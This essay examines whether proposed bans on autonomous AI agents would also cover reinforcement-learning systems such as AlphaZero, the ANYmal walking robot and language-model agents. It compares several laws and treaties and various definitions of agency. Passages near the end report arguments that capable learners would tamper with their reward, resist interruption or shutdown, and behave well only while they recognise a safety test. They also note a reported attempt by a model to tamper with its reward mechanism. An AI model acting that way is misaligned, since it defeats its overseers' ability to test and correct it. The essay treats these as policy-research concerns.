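# Should a ban on AI agents cover games, physics simulators and robot training?

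## Reinforcement learning in games, simulators and robots, and the idea of a tool-only regime

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The system tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts it to earn more reward. Engineers have used the method to produce superhuman chess and Go programs, controllers that keep four-legged robots upright, and language models that write software or carry out tasks on the web. Some people who worry about these language models want governments to allow AI tools, forbid autonomous general-purpose agents, and restrict the training that produces such agents. Read literally, such a restriction would also cover the chess programs and walking robots. Whether it should depends on how these systems differ and what they share, most obviously their training method.

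### The loop

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a function that maps what the system observes to what it does. It is now nearly always a neural network. The environment is the program or physical setting in which the system acts. At each step of training, the policy takes in an observation and puts out an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a reward, which is a number. After a batch of steps, a learning algorithm changes the network's weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) to make the better-rewarded behaviour more probable, and the process repeats.

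Training aims at more than the next reward. The usual target is the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineer picks. The sum gives an early action credit for a later result. A chess program trained only on immediate reward would have little to learn from, since almost every move in a game earns zero.

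In code, an environment needs only a simple interface. *mjlab*, an open-source framework for robot training (Zakka, Liao and colleagues, 2026), uses a standard one with two commands. "Reset" starts a new attempt, and "step" applies an action and returns the next observation, the reward and a signal for whether the attempt is over. The interface doesn't specify what the environment is, so it could be a chessboard, a simulated leg or a web browser.

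### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind built in 2017, is old by the field's standards but still the cleanest example of the loop. Until then, the strongest chess programs had judged positions by rules that human experts refined by hand over decades. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how DeepMind gave AlphaZero the rules of the game but no advice on how to play it.

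AlphaZero's network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and a number that estimates how the game will end. The weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first. To pick a move in training, the program simulates 800 continuations from the current position, focusing on moves that the network rates highly and that the search has not yet tried much. This search produces a new, usually better, set of move probabilities, and the program draws its move from them.

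In self-play, the learner plays both sides of the board. This is convenient because its opponent is always about as strong as it is and improves along with it. The only reward comes when the game ends, and the rules set it at +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The discounted sum of rewards therefore has only one term.

Then comes the update. Write *z* for the actual result, **p** for the network's move probabilities, **π** for the search's, and θ for the weights. Training adjusts θ to reduce

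l = (z − v)² − **π**·log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the network's forecast towards the actual result. The second pulls its move choices towards those the search found, and the third keeps the weights from growing large. A better network improves the search, which gives the network better targets to imitate. Silver and colleagues trained a program this way on 44 million games of chess in nine hours, using thousands of specialised chips. After four hours it was stronger than Stockfish, a champion chess engine of the time, and the finished version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish.

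The same algorithm also mastered Go and shogi (Japanese chess), and *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero with first showing that a game program could be both general and strong. "General" here describes the algorithm, not the trained networks. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, with inputs and outputs designed for that game's board and pieces, so the chess network cannot play Go at all.

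### A robot that learned to walk in twenty minutes

The second example is ANYmal, a four-legged robot shaped roughly like a dog, which the Swiss company ANYbotics developed for industrial maintenance. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained a policy that lets the robot walk over slopes, stairs and rubble. Training took under twenty minutes on a single workstation graphics card, whereas other researchers had needed 120 hours to train a comparable policy that could sense the terrain ahead.

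The policy receives a list of numbers fifty times a second. They cover the body's velocity and rotation, the direction of gravity, the position and speed of every joint, the policy's own previous output, the speed and heading the operator requested, and 108 measurements of the height of the ground nearby. *Isaac Gym* (2021), the paper on the simulator the team used, gives the total without the ground measurements as 48. The policy outputs twelve numbers, one target angle per joint, and a conventional controller turns those into motor torques.

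The reward is a weighted sum of nine terms, which shows how much human judgement goes into a skill the robot is said to teach itself. The main term rewards matching the commanded speed. It equals exp(−e²/0.25), where *e* is the error in metres per second, so a robot told to walk at 1 m/s scores 1 point at that speed and about 0.37 at half of it. A second term rewards turning at the commanded rate. Six more subtract points for bouncing, rolling and pitching, jerky joints, high torque, abrupt changes of command, and knocking the knees or shins against things. The researchers added the ninth, which rewards longer steps, because it made the gait look better.

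Training was fast because Rudin and colleagues simulated 4,096 robots in parallel. Each robot took 24 time steps, the algorithm updated the one policy they all shared, and the cycle repeated 1,500 times. The total was about 147 million time steps, or 34 days of continuous walking for one robot. The update rule, proximal policy optimisation, uses a second network to predict the discounted sum of rewards. It makes actions that do better than predicted more likely, while limiting how much the policy can change in each update. The discount factor was 0.99. At fifty time steps a second, a reward two seconds away counts for a little over a third of an immediate one, and a reward ten seconds away counts for less than one per cent, so rewards further off have almost no effect on what the policy learns.

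Two additions to the training got the policy from the simulator onto real ground. The first was a curriculum in which a robot that crossed its patch of terrain moved up to taller steps or steeper slopes, and one that covered less than half the required distance moved back down. Second, the team varied the friction of the ground, added noise to the sensor readings and shoved the simulated robots every ten seconds, so that the real world would look like one more variation. Early policies still satisfied the reward while trotting with a dragging leg or an oddly high body, and the researchers had to retune the reward's weights before a policy was fit for hardware. The policy on the physical robot can climb stairs, but it is frozen and no longer learns.

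The networks used to control walking robots are tiny. The more recent *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) trains a walking policy for another four-legged robot with three layers of 512, 256 and 128 artificial neurons. *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026) uses the same three layers, with 61 inputs and 14 outputs. This network has just under 200,000 weights, compared with billions in a large language model, and takes 0.2 milliseconds to make each decision.

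### What MuJoCo and Isaac compute

The robots in these experiments train inside a physics simulator. The simulator takes the position and velocity of every body part and the current motor commands, calculates the forces, moves everything forward by a few thousandths of a second, and repeats. Contact is the difficult part to simulate, such as when a foot hits the floor or a finger slides along a cube. MuJoCo, short for "multi-joint dynamics with contact", treats each moment of contact as an optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly and reliably. Google DeepMind bought it in 2021 and made its code public the next year. Google DeepMind's *Overview* of the software lists robotics, machine learning, biomechanics, animation and games among its intended uses. The physics engine itself contains no policy and learns nothing.

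Isaac is NVIDIA's family of counterparts to MuJoCo. Isaac Gym, which was used to train ANYmal, ran both the physics and the learning on one graphics card, which avoided slow data transfers between processors. According to *Isaac Lab* (2025), its successor adds realistic camera images, models of sensors and motors, and ready-made parts for assembling observations and rewards. It also connects to libraries of learning algorithms, so the simulator is harder to separate from the training software than it is with MuJoCo.

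Both families are heavily used and actively developed. In *MuJoCo Playground*, Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues (2025) describe the standard practice in four steps: build a simulated environment that resembles the real one, write a reward for the behaviour, train the policy, and put it on the robot. They did this for six robotic platforms in under eight weeks, including humanoids and a hand that turns a cube between its fingers. A four-legged robot learned basic walking on flat ground in five minutes of training on two consumer graphics cards. They say speed matters because nobody writes the right reward the first time. *NVIDIA Isaac Sim* (2026) lists research projects with teams of simulated soccer players and small wheeled robots that drift round corners, and *MO-Playground* (2026) treats this style of fast simulated training as well established.

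The two families have also begun to merge. MuJoCo Warp, a version of MuJoCo for graphics cards, was officially released in February 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *Changelog* (2026). It is now one of the physics solvers in Newton, an open-source engine that NVIDIA, Google DeepMind and Disney Research founded. Newton plugs into Isaac Lab, and NVIDIA was distributing a release candidate of Isaac Lab 3.0 in September 2026.

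NVIDIA's *Newton Adds Contact-Rich Manipulation and Locomotion Capabilities for Industrial Robotics* reports that the robotics company Skild AI uses the combination to train policies for assembling racks of computer hardware. Samsung plans to use Newton to generate training data for vision-language-action models, which are robot policies built on a pretrained model of images and text. The same simulator can therefore serve a single-purpose factory skill or a much broader robot model, and a regulator who looked only at the simulator could not tell which one it was being used to develop.

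### The same loop with a language model in it

A language model can be trained in the same loop with few changes. The observation is text, made up of the task and any results so far, such as the contents of a file, an error message or a web page. The action is also text, and the surrounding software carries out part of it as a command, a search or a click. The environment is a walled-off computer or a browser. The model gets a reward if its finished program passes its tests or its answer to a research question is correct, and the update makes the text that led to success more probable. One large difference is that AlphaZero and the ANYmal policy began from random weights, whereas a language model has already learned to predict an enormous quantity of human writing before it enters the loop. Practice on many such tasks makes the model better at finishing long jobs without help, and the result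 is a language-model agent. Zakka and colleagues report that AI coding agents wrote several recent contributions to *mjlab*, which is itself used to train other systems in this kind of loop, from start to finish.

### Tools without agents

A tool-only regime permits AI tools and narrow systems (those that can do only a few kinds of task, however well) and forbids autonomous general agents. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, among others, argues for something close to this in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He holds that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that people can have most of what they want from AI without building anything that has all three. *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) sorts systems into tiers of risk by the same three properties. Neither proposal is directed at chess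 programs. Aguirre counts superhuman Go play among the successes of narrow AI, which he expects to "empower humanity".

This aim is hard to turn into a rule. Autonomy and generality are properties of a finished system, but a government that wants to prevent a dangerous agent from being built has to act while the system is still in training. The natural target is agentic training, which rewards a system for reaching goals through sequences of its own actions. But that definition fits AlphaZero's 44 million games and 4,096 simulated robots climbing stairs as well as it fits a language model learning to repair software. A ban on agentic training would therefore cover all three, and exempting the chess program and the robots would require some other criterion.

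## How proposed bans and existing laws treat narrow systems

Several laws and proposals already distinguish narrow AI systems from general ones, and almost all of them would leave an ordinary chess program or walking robot unrestricted. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, both in force, put duties on companies that develop general AI models but don't forbid anyone to train them. The rest are proposals for a ban or something close to one. Some of these texts classify systems by what the finished system can do, others by how much computation goes into training it, and one also by the subject of the research. A further proposal would forbid agents that plan over long horizons, so its scope depends on what counts as an agent. AlphaZero is an easy case for most of these laws and proposals, but very large training runs on narrow subjects and general models trained on a game are harder.

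### Tests of the finished system

Aguirre would start with liability law, because large-scale regulation takes years. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he proposes strict liability for developers of systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly capable. Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm even if nobody can prove carelessness. In some cases Aguirre would add personal criminal liability. A developer whose system lacks one of the three properties could claim a "safe harbor" and face only the ordinary rules, under which the victim has to show fault. A self-driving car, one of his examples, is autonomous but narrow, so it would stay under its considerable existing regulation with no extra liability. Developers of systems that lack two of the properties could claim the safe harbor even more easily.

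AlphaGo, the Go program that DeepMind built before AlphaZero, belongs to that last group. In the next chapter, *Engineering the future*, Aguirre puts it among the "least problematic" systems because it is capable "but narrow and very controllable". His other examples are an auction-bidding bot, which is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable, and a small language model, which is general but neither autonomous nor especially capable. ANYmal's walking policy would fit best beside the bidding bot, because it moves the robot's legs without a human approving each step but only controls walking.

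Licences would come later. Aguirre's tiers run from simple notification to numerical guarantees of safety, security and controllability, which a developer would have to give before development began. The tiers mainly follow general capability, but a narrow system doesn't automatically get a low one. Aguirre thinks an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier "even if narrow and passive", because some uses are especially risky. This wouldn't raise the tier of a chess program, but it might raise that of a robot controller, depending on what the robot is for.

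A broadly worded ban could also cover a narrow system by accident. Aguirre would forbid developing some systems as intrinsically dangerous, including those "that can autonomously self-improve". A carelessly drafted statute that used this phrase could cover AlphaZero, which improved by playing against itself. Aguirre almost certainly doesn't intend this, given how he classifies AlphaGo, but judges would apply the wording of the statute.

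Breadth also separates a chess program from the main target of a US bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026. Their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* first defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A second definition covers any system able to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity. AlphaZero meets neither definition, but it might meet the first without the words about breadth. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, paraphrased that definition for the Associated Press as a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", which a superhuman chess program arguably does. The difference would matter to developers because the bill's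 penalties include up to 20 years in prison.

The clause about easy modification addresses a loophole. A company could train a general model until it did nothing but play chess, then call it a chess program. The ban would still apply if a little more training would restore the model's general abilities. AlphaZero's chess network has no general abilities to restore. However, the summary gives no measure of "easily", and some systems will fall between these two cases.

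The bill would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency has written its rules, but the summary doesn't define "advanced". A very large robot-training run could therefore fall outside the permanent ban but still be paused. Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a "foundation model" as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A chess network meets none of these conditions. The first two concern how the developer made the model, and they are useful to a regulator who wants to act early because the data and the design are usually known before training ends. But they fit reinforcement learning poorly, because the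 system produces much of its own data by acting. The definition doesn't make clear whether a thousand simulated games, or a thousand robot tasks, would count as a broad data set.

The EU's AI Act has the vaguest wording of these measures. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other products. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they are put on the market, so a university's experimental chess network falls outside it both because it is narrow and because it is used only for research. The European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, decided that nobody could draw up a precise list of the abilities that make a model general, so it chose training computation as a measure that is simpler to check.

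### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no finished system to test.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provisionally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. This threshold is roughly the amount of compute used to train a model with a billion weights on a large amount of data. The Commission added the output condition because a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and in its view no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities.

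One of the Commission's examples is a model trained specifically to play chess or video games using 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold. It should not count as general-purpose because it generates neither language nor pictures, and its narrow range of abilities confirms this. The Commission treats a model of weather patterns or physical systems the same way. None of the examples is a robot controller, but the same reasoning would apply to ANYmal's policy, which outputs only twelve joint angles.

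The compute figure and the output condition create only a presumption, which the wording of the Act can override to exclude a model or include one. A speech-transcription model of 10²⁴ FLOP generates text and exceeds the compute threshold, yet the Commission would exclude it if transcription is all it can do well. A model that fails the presumption is still general-purpose if it turns out to have significant generality. This second exception could one day apply to a robot model that outputs only movements but can do most household jobs. It could also apply to game-playing models. The Commission treats "playing chess or video games" as one narrow set of tasks, which is reasonable for a program that plays a single game but much less convincing for one that can learn any new game in minutes.

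The 10²³ figure has not changed so far. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of compute thresholds among the Commission's priorities for the year, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law-firm update from the end of July, still gives the same number. A robot controller that isn't general-purpose can still fall under other parts of the AI Act, which treat AI in the safety components of certain products as "high-risk", however narrow it is. Amendments passed in 2026 mean those rules no longer apply directly to AI in machinery, which is now covered by the EU's separate regulation on machines. The Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent protections to that regulation, according to Mayer Brown. European law therefore treats a factory arm mainly as a machine that could injure someone, and that danger depends little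 on how general its software is.

The EU imposes documentation requirements on AI models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training outright above similar thresholds, for a coalition led by the United States and China. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it with current methods.

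The treaty's definitions are deliberately broad. Article II defines "artificial intelligence" as any computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning or action. The drafters concede that this is "possibly too broad", since it could include spellcheckers, which nobody wants to regulate. A "training run" is any process that optimises a model's parameters, with listed examples including reinforcement learning and "iterative self-play or curriculum training". AlphaZero learned by self-play and ANYmal's policy used a curriculum, so the treaty would cover both methods by name.

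Most such runs would be allowed because they are small. Article IV would let anyone carry out a run below 10²² FLOP without permission. That is about a week's work for 16 of NVIDIA's H100 data-centre chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025. ANYmal's training took twenty minutes on one workstation card and used far less computation. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance and use only techniques from an approved list. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing. The treaty would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, or above 10²³ for "post-training", meaning further training of an existing model.

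These thresholds apply regardless of subject matter, so 10²⁴ operations spent on chess count the same as 10²⁴ spent on text. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the resulting system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. Instead, they let the treaty's technical body grant carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its director deems safe. A carve-out could allow a run above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or give runs in the middle band a presumption of approval. The list doesn't include games or robots other than vehicles, so a very large run for either would depend on the director's judgement.

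Part of the computation in a robot training run like ANYmal's goes into simulating physics, and the treaty's definitions don't make clear whether that part counts. This makes no difference for small runs, but it could matter to a developer close to a threshold.

Aguirre also proposes two hard caps on compute, with no exception for narrow systems. One limits the total computation behind any model's output to 10²⁷ FLOP, and the other limits the rate at which a model runs to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. A chess program above either cap would be illegal, even though it would face the lightest liability. This would have had little practical effect when he wrote, since no one had trained a system of any kind with 10²⁷ FLOP. He calls compute a proxy for capability, "which is then a proxy for risk", and wants the caps mainly as a backstop.

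Fixed thresholds also go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. If regulators lowered a threshold of 10²² FLOP at the same rate, it would fall to about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in five years. Game and robot researchers who had never needed permission might then need it, even though their systems had become no more dangerous. The treaty's limits on research are partly meant to slow the fall in the computation needed.

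### Exempting a field of research

Article VIII of the treaty restricts research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. Application-specific work is "permitted and encouraged" if it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". Examples include drug discovery, climate modelling and "robotics for specific tasks". Scher and colleagues don't mention games, but work on a better chess engine would seem to be allowed.

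A project can meet the first of the exemption's two conditions and still fail the second. Proximal policy optimisation, the update rule that trained ANYmal's policy, is an example. OpenAI researchers published it in 2017 and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games, which are highly application-specific. OpenAI later used the same rule to train ChatGPT. Article VIII would have allowed the work on simulated robots, but the rule itself might have counted as restricted research, which includes better methods for training general-purpose systems. In 2017 few people could have said with confidence which description fitted. The exemption is therefore much safer for an engineer who applies known methods to a new robot than for one who invents a method and first tests it on a robot.

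Permission under Article VIII wouldn't lift the limits in Article IV either. A laboratory doing robotics research that the treaty encourages would still need inspectors for a training run above 10²² FLOP and a carve-out for one above 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Who decides

The texts also differ in who applies the test, and in whether a developer needs permission first.

| Text | What it classifies | What exempts a chess program | Who decides |
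|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre, liability rules | The finished system | Lack of generality | A legal process in which the developer makes the case for safety |
| Scher and colleagues, Article IV | The training run | Less than 10²² FLOP, or a carve-out | The technical body, subject to US and Chinese vetoes |
| Scher and colleagues, Article VIII | The research | A specific application with no general advance | The technical body's research division |
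| Sanders and Casar | The system, and what it could easily become | No human-level ability across many domains | A new federal agency |
| EU AI Act | The model on the market | No significant generality | The developer first, then the Commission and the EU's Court of Justice |
| SB 53 | The model, its data and its design | Failure to meet any part of the definition | The developer first, then the state's attorney general |

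In Europe and California, a company that trains a chess program reads the definition, concludes that it doesn't apply and carries on. Somebody may later disagree, because the European Commission's guidelines aren't binding and its *General FAQ* says a case-by-case assessment will always be necessary. But a mistake about a chess program harms nobody in the meantime, and the usual remedy is documentation or a fine.

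A treaty meant to prevent a single catastrophic run can't leave the judgement to developers in the same way. Scher and colleagues put the burden on anyone who wants to do a large run. Their draft presumes that unauthorised development above the limits is aimed at creating superintelligence, so an unapproved chess run of 10²⁵ FLOP would legally count as an attempt to build one. The director of the technical body could also tighten the thresholds or the research boundaries immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it. A robotics company could therefore buy chips for a legal run and find that the run had become illegal by the time it switched them on. These burdens may be justified if the danger is as great as Scher and colleagues believe, but they would fall on people whose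 work the treaty is supposed to encourage.

### A general model trained on a game

Suppose a company uses reinforcement learning to train a large language model to play a strategy game. A rule that exempts narrow training would exempt this project, but a rule that exempts only narrow systems would not, because the model itself is not narrow.

In this case, the duties under European law depend on who does the training and how much compute it uses. If the model's original developer does it, the European Commission treats the game training as a later stage of the same model's development, and the developer's existing duties continue. If another company does it, that company takes on a provider's duties only if its training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, that means more than 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of game training, and the Commission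 accepts that few modifications are currently that large. SB 53 adds all the training operations together, including later reinforcement learning on games, and its stricter category, the "frontier model", begins at 10²⁶ operations.

Scher and colleagues come closest to a direct answer. Their draft counts any further training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training, whatever the subject. By their count, between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have released the weights of many of them, so governments can't stop people from running them but can try to stop large modifications. Under this rule, the company in the example could use up to 10²² FLOP on its game without asking anyone and up to 10²³ with the inspectors' approval, but no more without a carve-out. Oddly, anyone who resumed training an old chess network would be limited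 to 10²³ FLOP, while a competitor who trained a new one from scratch could use up to 10²⁴.

Under Sanders and Casar's proposal, whether a model trained on games is covered depends on how broad the model is, and it may have been broad before it played any games. Game training could matter more under Aguirre's scheme. There, a general and capable model that only answers questions has a safe harbour because it is passive. If thousands of games taught it to pursue goals through long sequences of actions outside the games too, it would gain autonomy, the third property after generality and capability, and lose the safe harbour. The developer or a regulator would have to test the model after training to find out whether this had happened.

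None of these texts treats a training run differently if practice at a game also improves a general model at other tasks. If such practice does improve other abilities, a developer could train a general agent's abilities under the label of chess or *StarCraft*, and only limits on compute would restrict this.

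## Whether a game-playing or robot-control policy is an agent

A law against autonomous agents has to define them, and researchers' definitions conflict even on simple machines. Five systems show the differences: a thermostat that turns on a heater when a room gets cold, ANYmal's walking policy, AlphaZero, a language-model agent, and a protein-structure predictor, which takes in the sequence of a protein's building blocks and outputs the protein's folded shape.

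### The textbook definition

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), the leading AI textbook, defines an agent as anything that "can be viewed as" perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, such as motors. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) put this first among seven definitions they compare in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. Under Russell and Norvig's definition, a thermostat is an agent, since it has a thermometer and a switch. So are the walking policy, AlphaZero and the language-model agent.

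The protein predictor is harder to classify. It reads an input and produces an output, but nothing in its surroundings responds. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, uses a later wording of the same definition and counts uttering a word as an action, so printing a protein's shape might be one too. A narrower definition that Stan Franklin and Art Graesser proposed in 1997 excludes the predictor. Their autonomous agent acts over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, and so affects what it will sense later, whereas the shape the predictor outputs for one protein has no effect on which protein it receives next. The thermostat still meets this definition, unless "its own agenda" excludes a temperature that somebody chose with a dial. That reading would also exclude ANYmal's policy, which follows the speed and heading its operator requests.

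Reinforcement learning researchers use the word even more loosely, calling whatever does the learning "the agent". A statute that took its definition from either source would cover every chess program and many household devices.

### Responding to a changed world

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. The definition is meant to separate agents from objects that merely happen to produce a good result. One of the paper's examples is a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock would be no different if the pipe were wider, but a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if its customers became more sensitive to cost.

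They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it aimed with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand one otherwise. If the mouse aims right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

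and if it aims left, 0.30. Now suppose the experimenter starts putting the cheese on the right only one time in ten. The two figures swap, and a mouse that has had the chance to learn about the change will aim left. It will also switch sides if the ice gets so bad that it usually slips. From responses like these, Kenton and colleagues' algorithm infers that the mouse's direction is a decision and the cheese its objective.

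Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent only if it can learn that its actions now have different effects, which most trained policies can't do. If someone replaced a heater with a cooler, the existing thermostat would keep switching it on in a cold room, so they conclude that the thermostat is not an agent. They say the same of most policies produced by reinforcement learning, because the weights no longer change. The policy that controls ANYmal, a four-legged robot, fits this description. If an engineer wired the robot's knee motors backwards, it would presumably keep falling over until somebody retrained it.

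But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, and training in a simulator with reversed knees would have produced a different walking policy. So each system, taken together with the process that produced it, is an agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

AlphaZero falls in between. Its network is also fixed after training, but the full program searches future positions using the rules of the game. If chess changed so that stalemate counted as a win for the side that forced it, and the program were given the new rule, the search would, without retraining, start to favour any stalemates it could find, although the network's outputs would still reflect the old rule. A language-model agent passes more easily. Its weights are usually fixed while it works,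 but if a user tells it that a familiar command now deletes files, it can stop using that command.

The protein predictor is an awkward case because it doesn't adapt by itself, but its training process probably counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues analyse a common setup where one network picks actions and a second, the critic, predicts the reward. The critic's only objective is to reduce its prediction error. Under their method it counts as an agent, because its predictions would change if the rewards did. A protein predictor also learns by reducing its errors, so the same reasoning applies.

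Under the causal definition, a rule about finished systems would not cover ANYmal's policy, but a rule about training would, along with much of the rest of machine learning. The test is also hard to apply. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that a modeller can draw essentially the same causal model in two ways, and that Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent in one drawing and none in the other. In a legal dispute, the developer and the regulator could each choose the drawing that supported their case.

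### Whether reward makes a reward-seeker

K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, also distinguished a training process from what it produces. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that reinforcement learning systems do not seek rewards and need not produce agents. Only the training algorithm uses the reward. For example, the reward isn't among the inputs to ANYmal's policy, and nobody needs to calculate one when the robot climbs a real staircase. Drexler adds that pooling experience blurs the idea of an individual's reward, and ANYmal's training pooled the experience of 4,096 simulated robots in one policy.

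AlphaZero is a little closer to a reward-seeker, because it searches for moves that lead to a win, which is what the reward measured. Still, it searches only legal moves, which don't include tampering with the scoreboard.

Drexler used this argument to support a broader view that AI developers would supply specialised services, with agents as one kind of product among many. In a retrospective on *Reframing Superintelligence* four years later, he acknowledged that language models had not fit this view, since one general technology provided translation, conversation, code and much else. That weakens his forecast more than his point about reward. Even in 2019, he warned that systems driven by reinforcement learning remain potentially dangerous.

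There are two replies to him. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that training can leave a system with an internal goal of its own, which may match the intended one in every training example and diverge from it later. Michael Cohen, one of the co-authors, went further in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy. He argued that a learner does better in a complicated world if it considers many hypotheses about what brings reward and acts on what it learns. One such hypothesis is that interfering with the reward mechanism would bring a lot of reward. Sufficiently advanced learners would therefore tend to seek reward after all, and to remove anything that might interrupt it. Bengio and colleagues report that one AI developer had already seen a model try and fail to tamper with its reward mechanism.

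Cohen's argument assumes a system that can form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people can. A walking policy that receives only operator commands and readings of its own body and the ground falls far short of this. A language-model agent has been trained on text about reinforcement learning, and in some environments it may be able to open the program that grades it. Drexler's point therefore seems right for ANYmal and AlphaZero, but the replies to it are strong when the trained system is a capable language model.

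### Planning over a long horizon

In a 2024 article in *Science*, Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell turned this worry into a policy proposal on "long-term planning agents". Such an agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer plan A to plan B when it expects A to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon. Cohen says the central example in current research is a reinforcement learning agent with a long horizon.

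According to CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from Cohen's research centre at Berkeley, the co-authors want governments to ban developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and to strictly control the resources needed to build them. They don't think testing can replace the ban, because an agent that recognises a safety test has a reason to behave well until the test is over, and giving it a genuine chance to escape human control would be reckless. Cohen expects tests that rely on tricking the agent to work for years and then fail on the first agent that recognises the trick.

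Under the proposal, a system is "dangerously capable" if its developer used enough resources to train it that it might have dangerous abilities. Osogami points out that the *Science* article gives no figure for this and that training compute is the only specific criterion it suggests. In the Center for AI Policy interview, Cohen said a regulator might set the threshold by listing the abilities an agent would need to escape human control, then estimating the resources and the kind of training that could produce them. Systems trained with less would be exempt, as would systems that purely imitate people. He called a compute limit crude and put it anywhere from "10 to the 20 something" to "10 to the 30 something" FLOP. He conceded that the limit would certainly cover some harmless systems, but he didn't think governments could wait for a better one.

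Osogami's main objection is that training compute doesn't measure what an agent can work out while running. AlphaZero is a small example, since its search adds considerably to what its network can do alone.

The definition also leaves open how long a "long" horizon is. The discount factor provides one measure. At ANYmal's setting of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its weight. The robot takes only two seconds to complete 100 steps. In chess, 100 steps are fifty moves by each player, enough for a whole game. A language-model agent that issues one command a minute takes an hour and forty minutes. To give a reward a week away the same weight, ANYmal's engineers would have needed a discount factor of about 0.99999997.

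The walking policy is therefore not a long-term planner on any ordinary reading. It doesn't produce plans either, since it outputs one set of joint angles at a time. The thermostat and the protein predictor don't plan either. AlphaZero, however, fits the wording fairly well, because its search compares sequences of moves and its training doesn't discount later rewards, so a win on move 150 is worth as much as a win on move 20. The definition doesn't specify whether to count steps or hours, which matters because a computer may finish the game in seconds. If AlphaZero does qualify, only the capability threshold keeps it legal, and a threshold based purely on compute would ban a chess program trained on a large enough scale. A language-model agent that learned from the results of long tasks fits the definition better, and its capability is much harder to bound.

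Horizon matters for safety because gaining resources or avoiding shutdown usually means giving up some reward now for more later. Training that gives almost no weight to anything ten seconds away doesn't encourage this. Cohen has proposed an agent that deliberately uses this principle. It works with a person in a sealed room, and it stops being able to earn reward before the door opens. Nothing that happens outside afterwards can increase its reward, so it has no incentive to influence the outside world, even if it understands that world very well.

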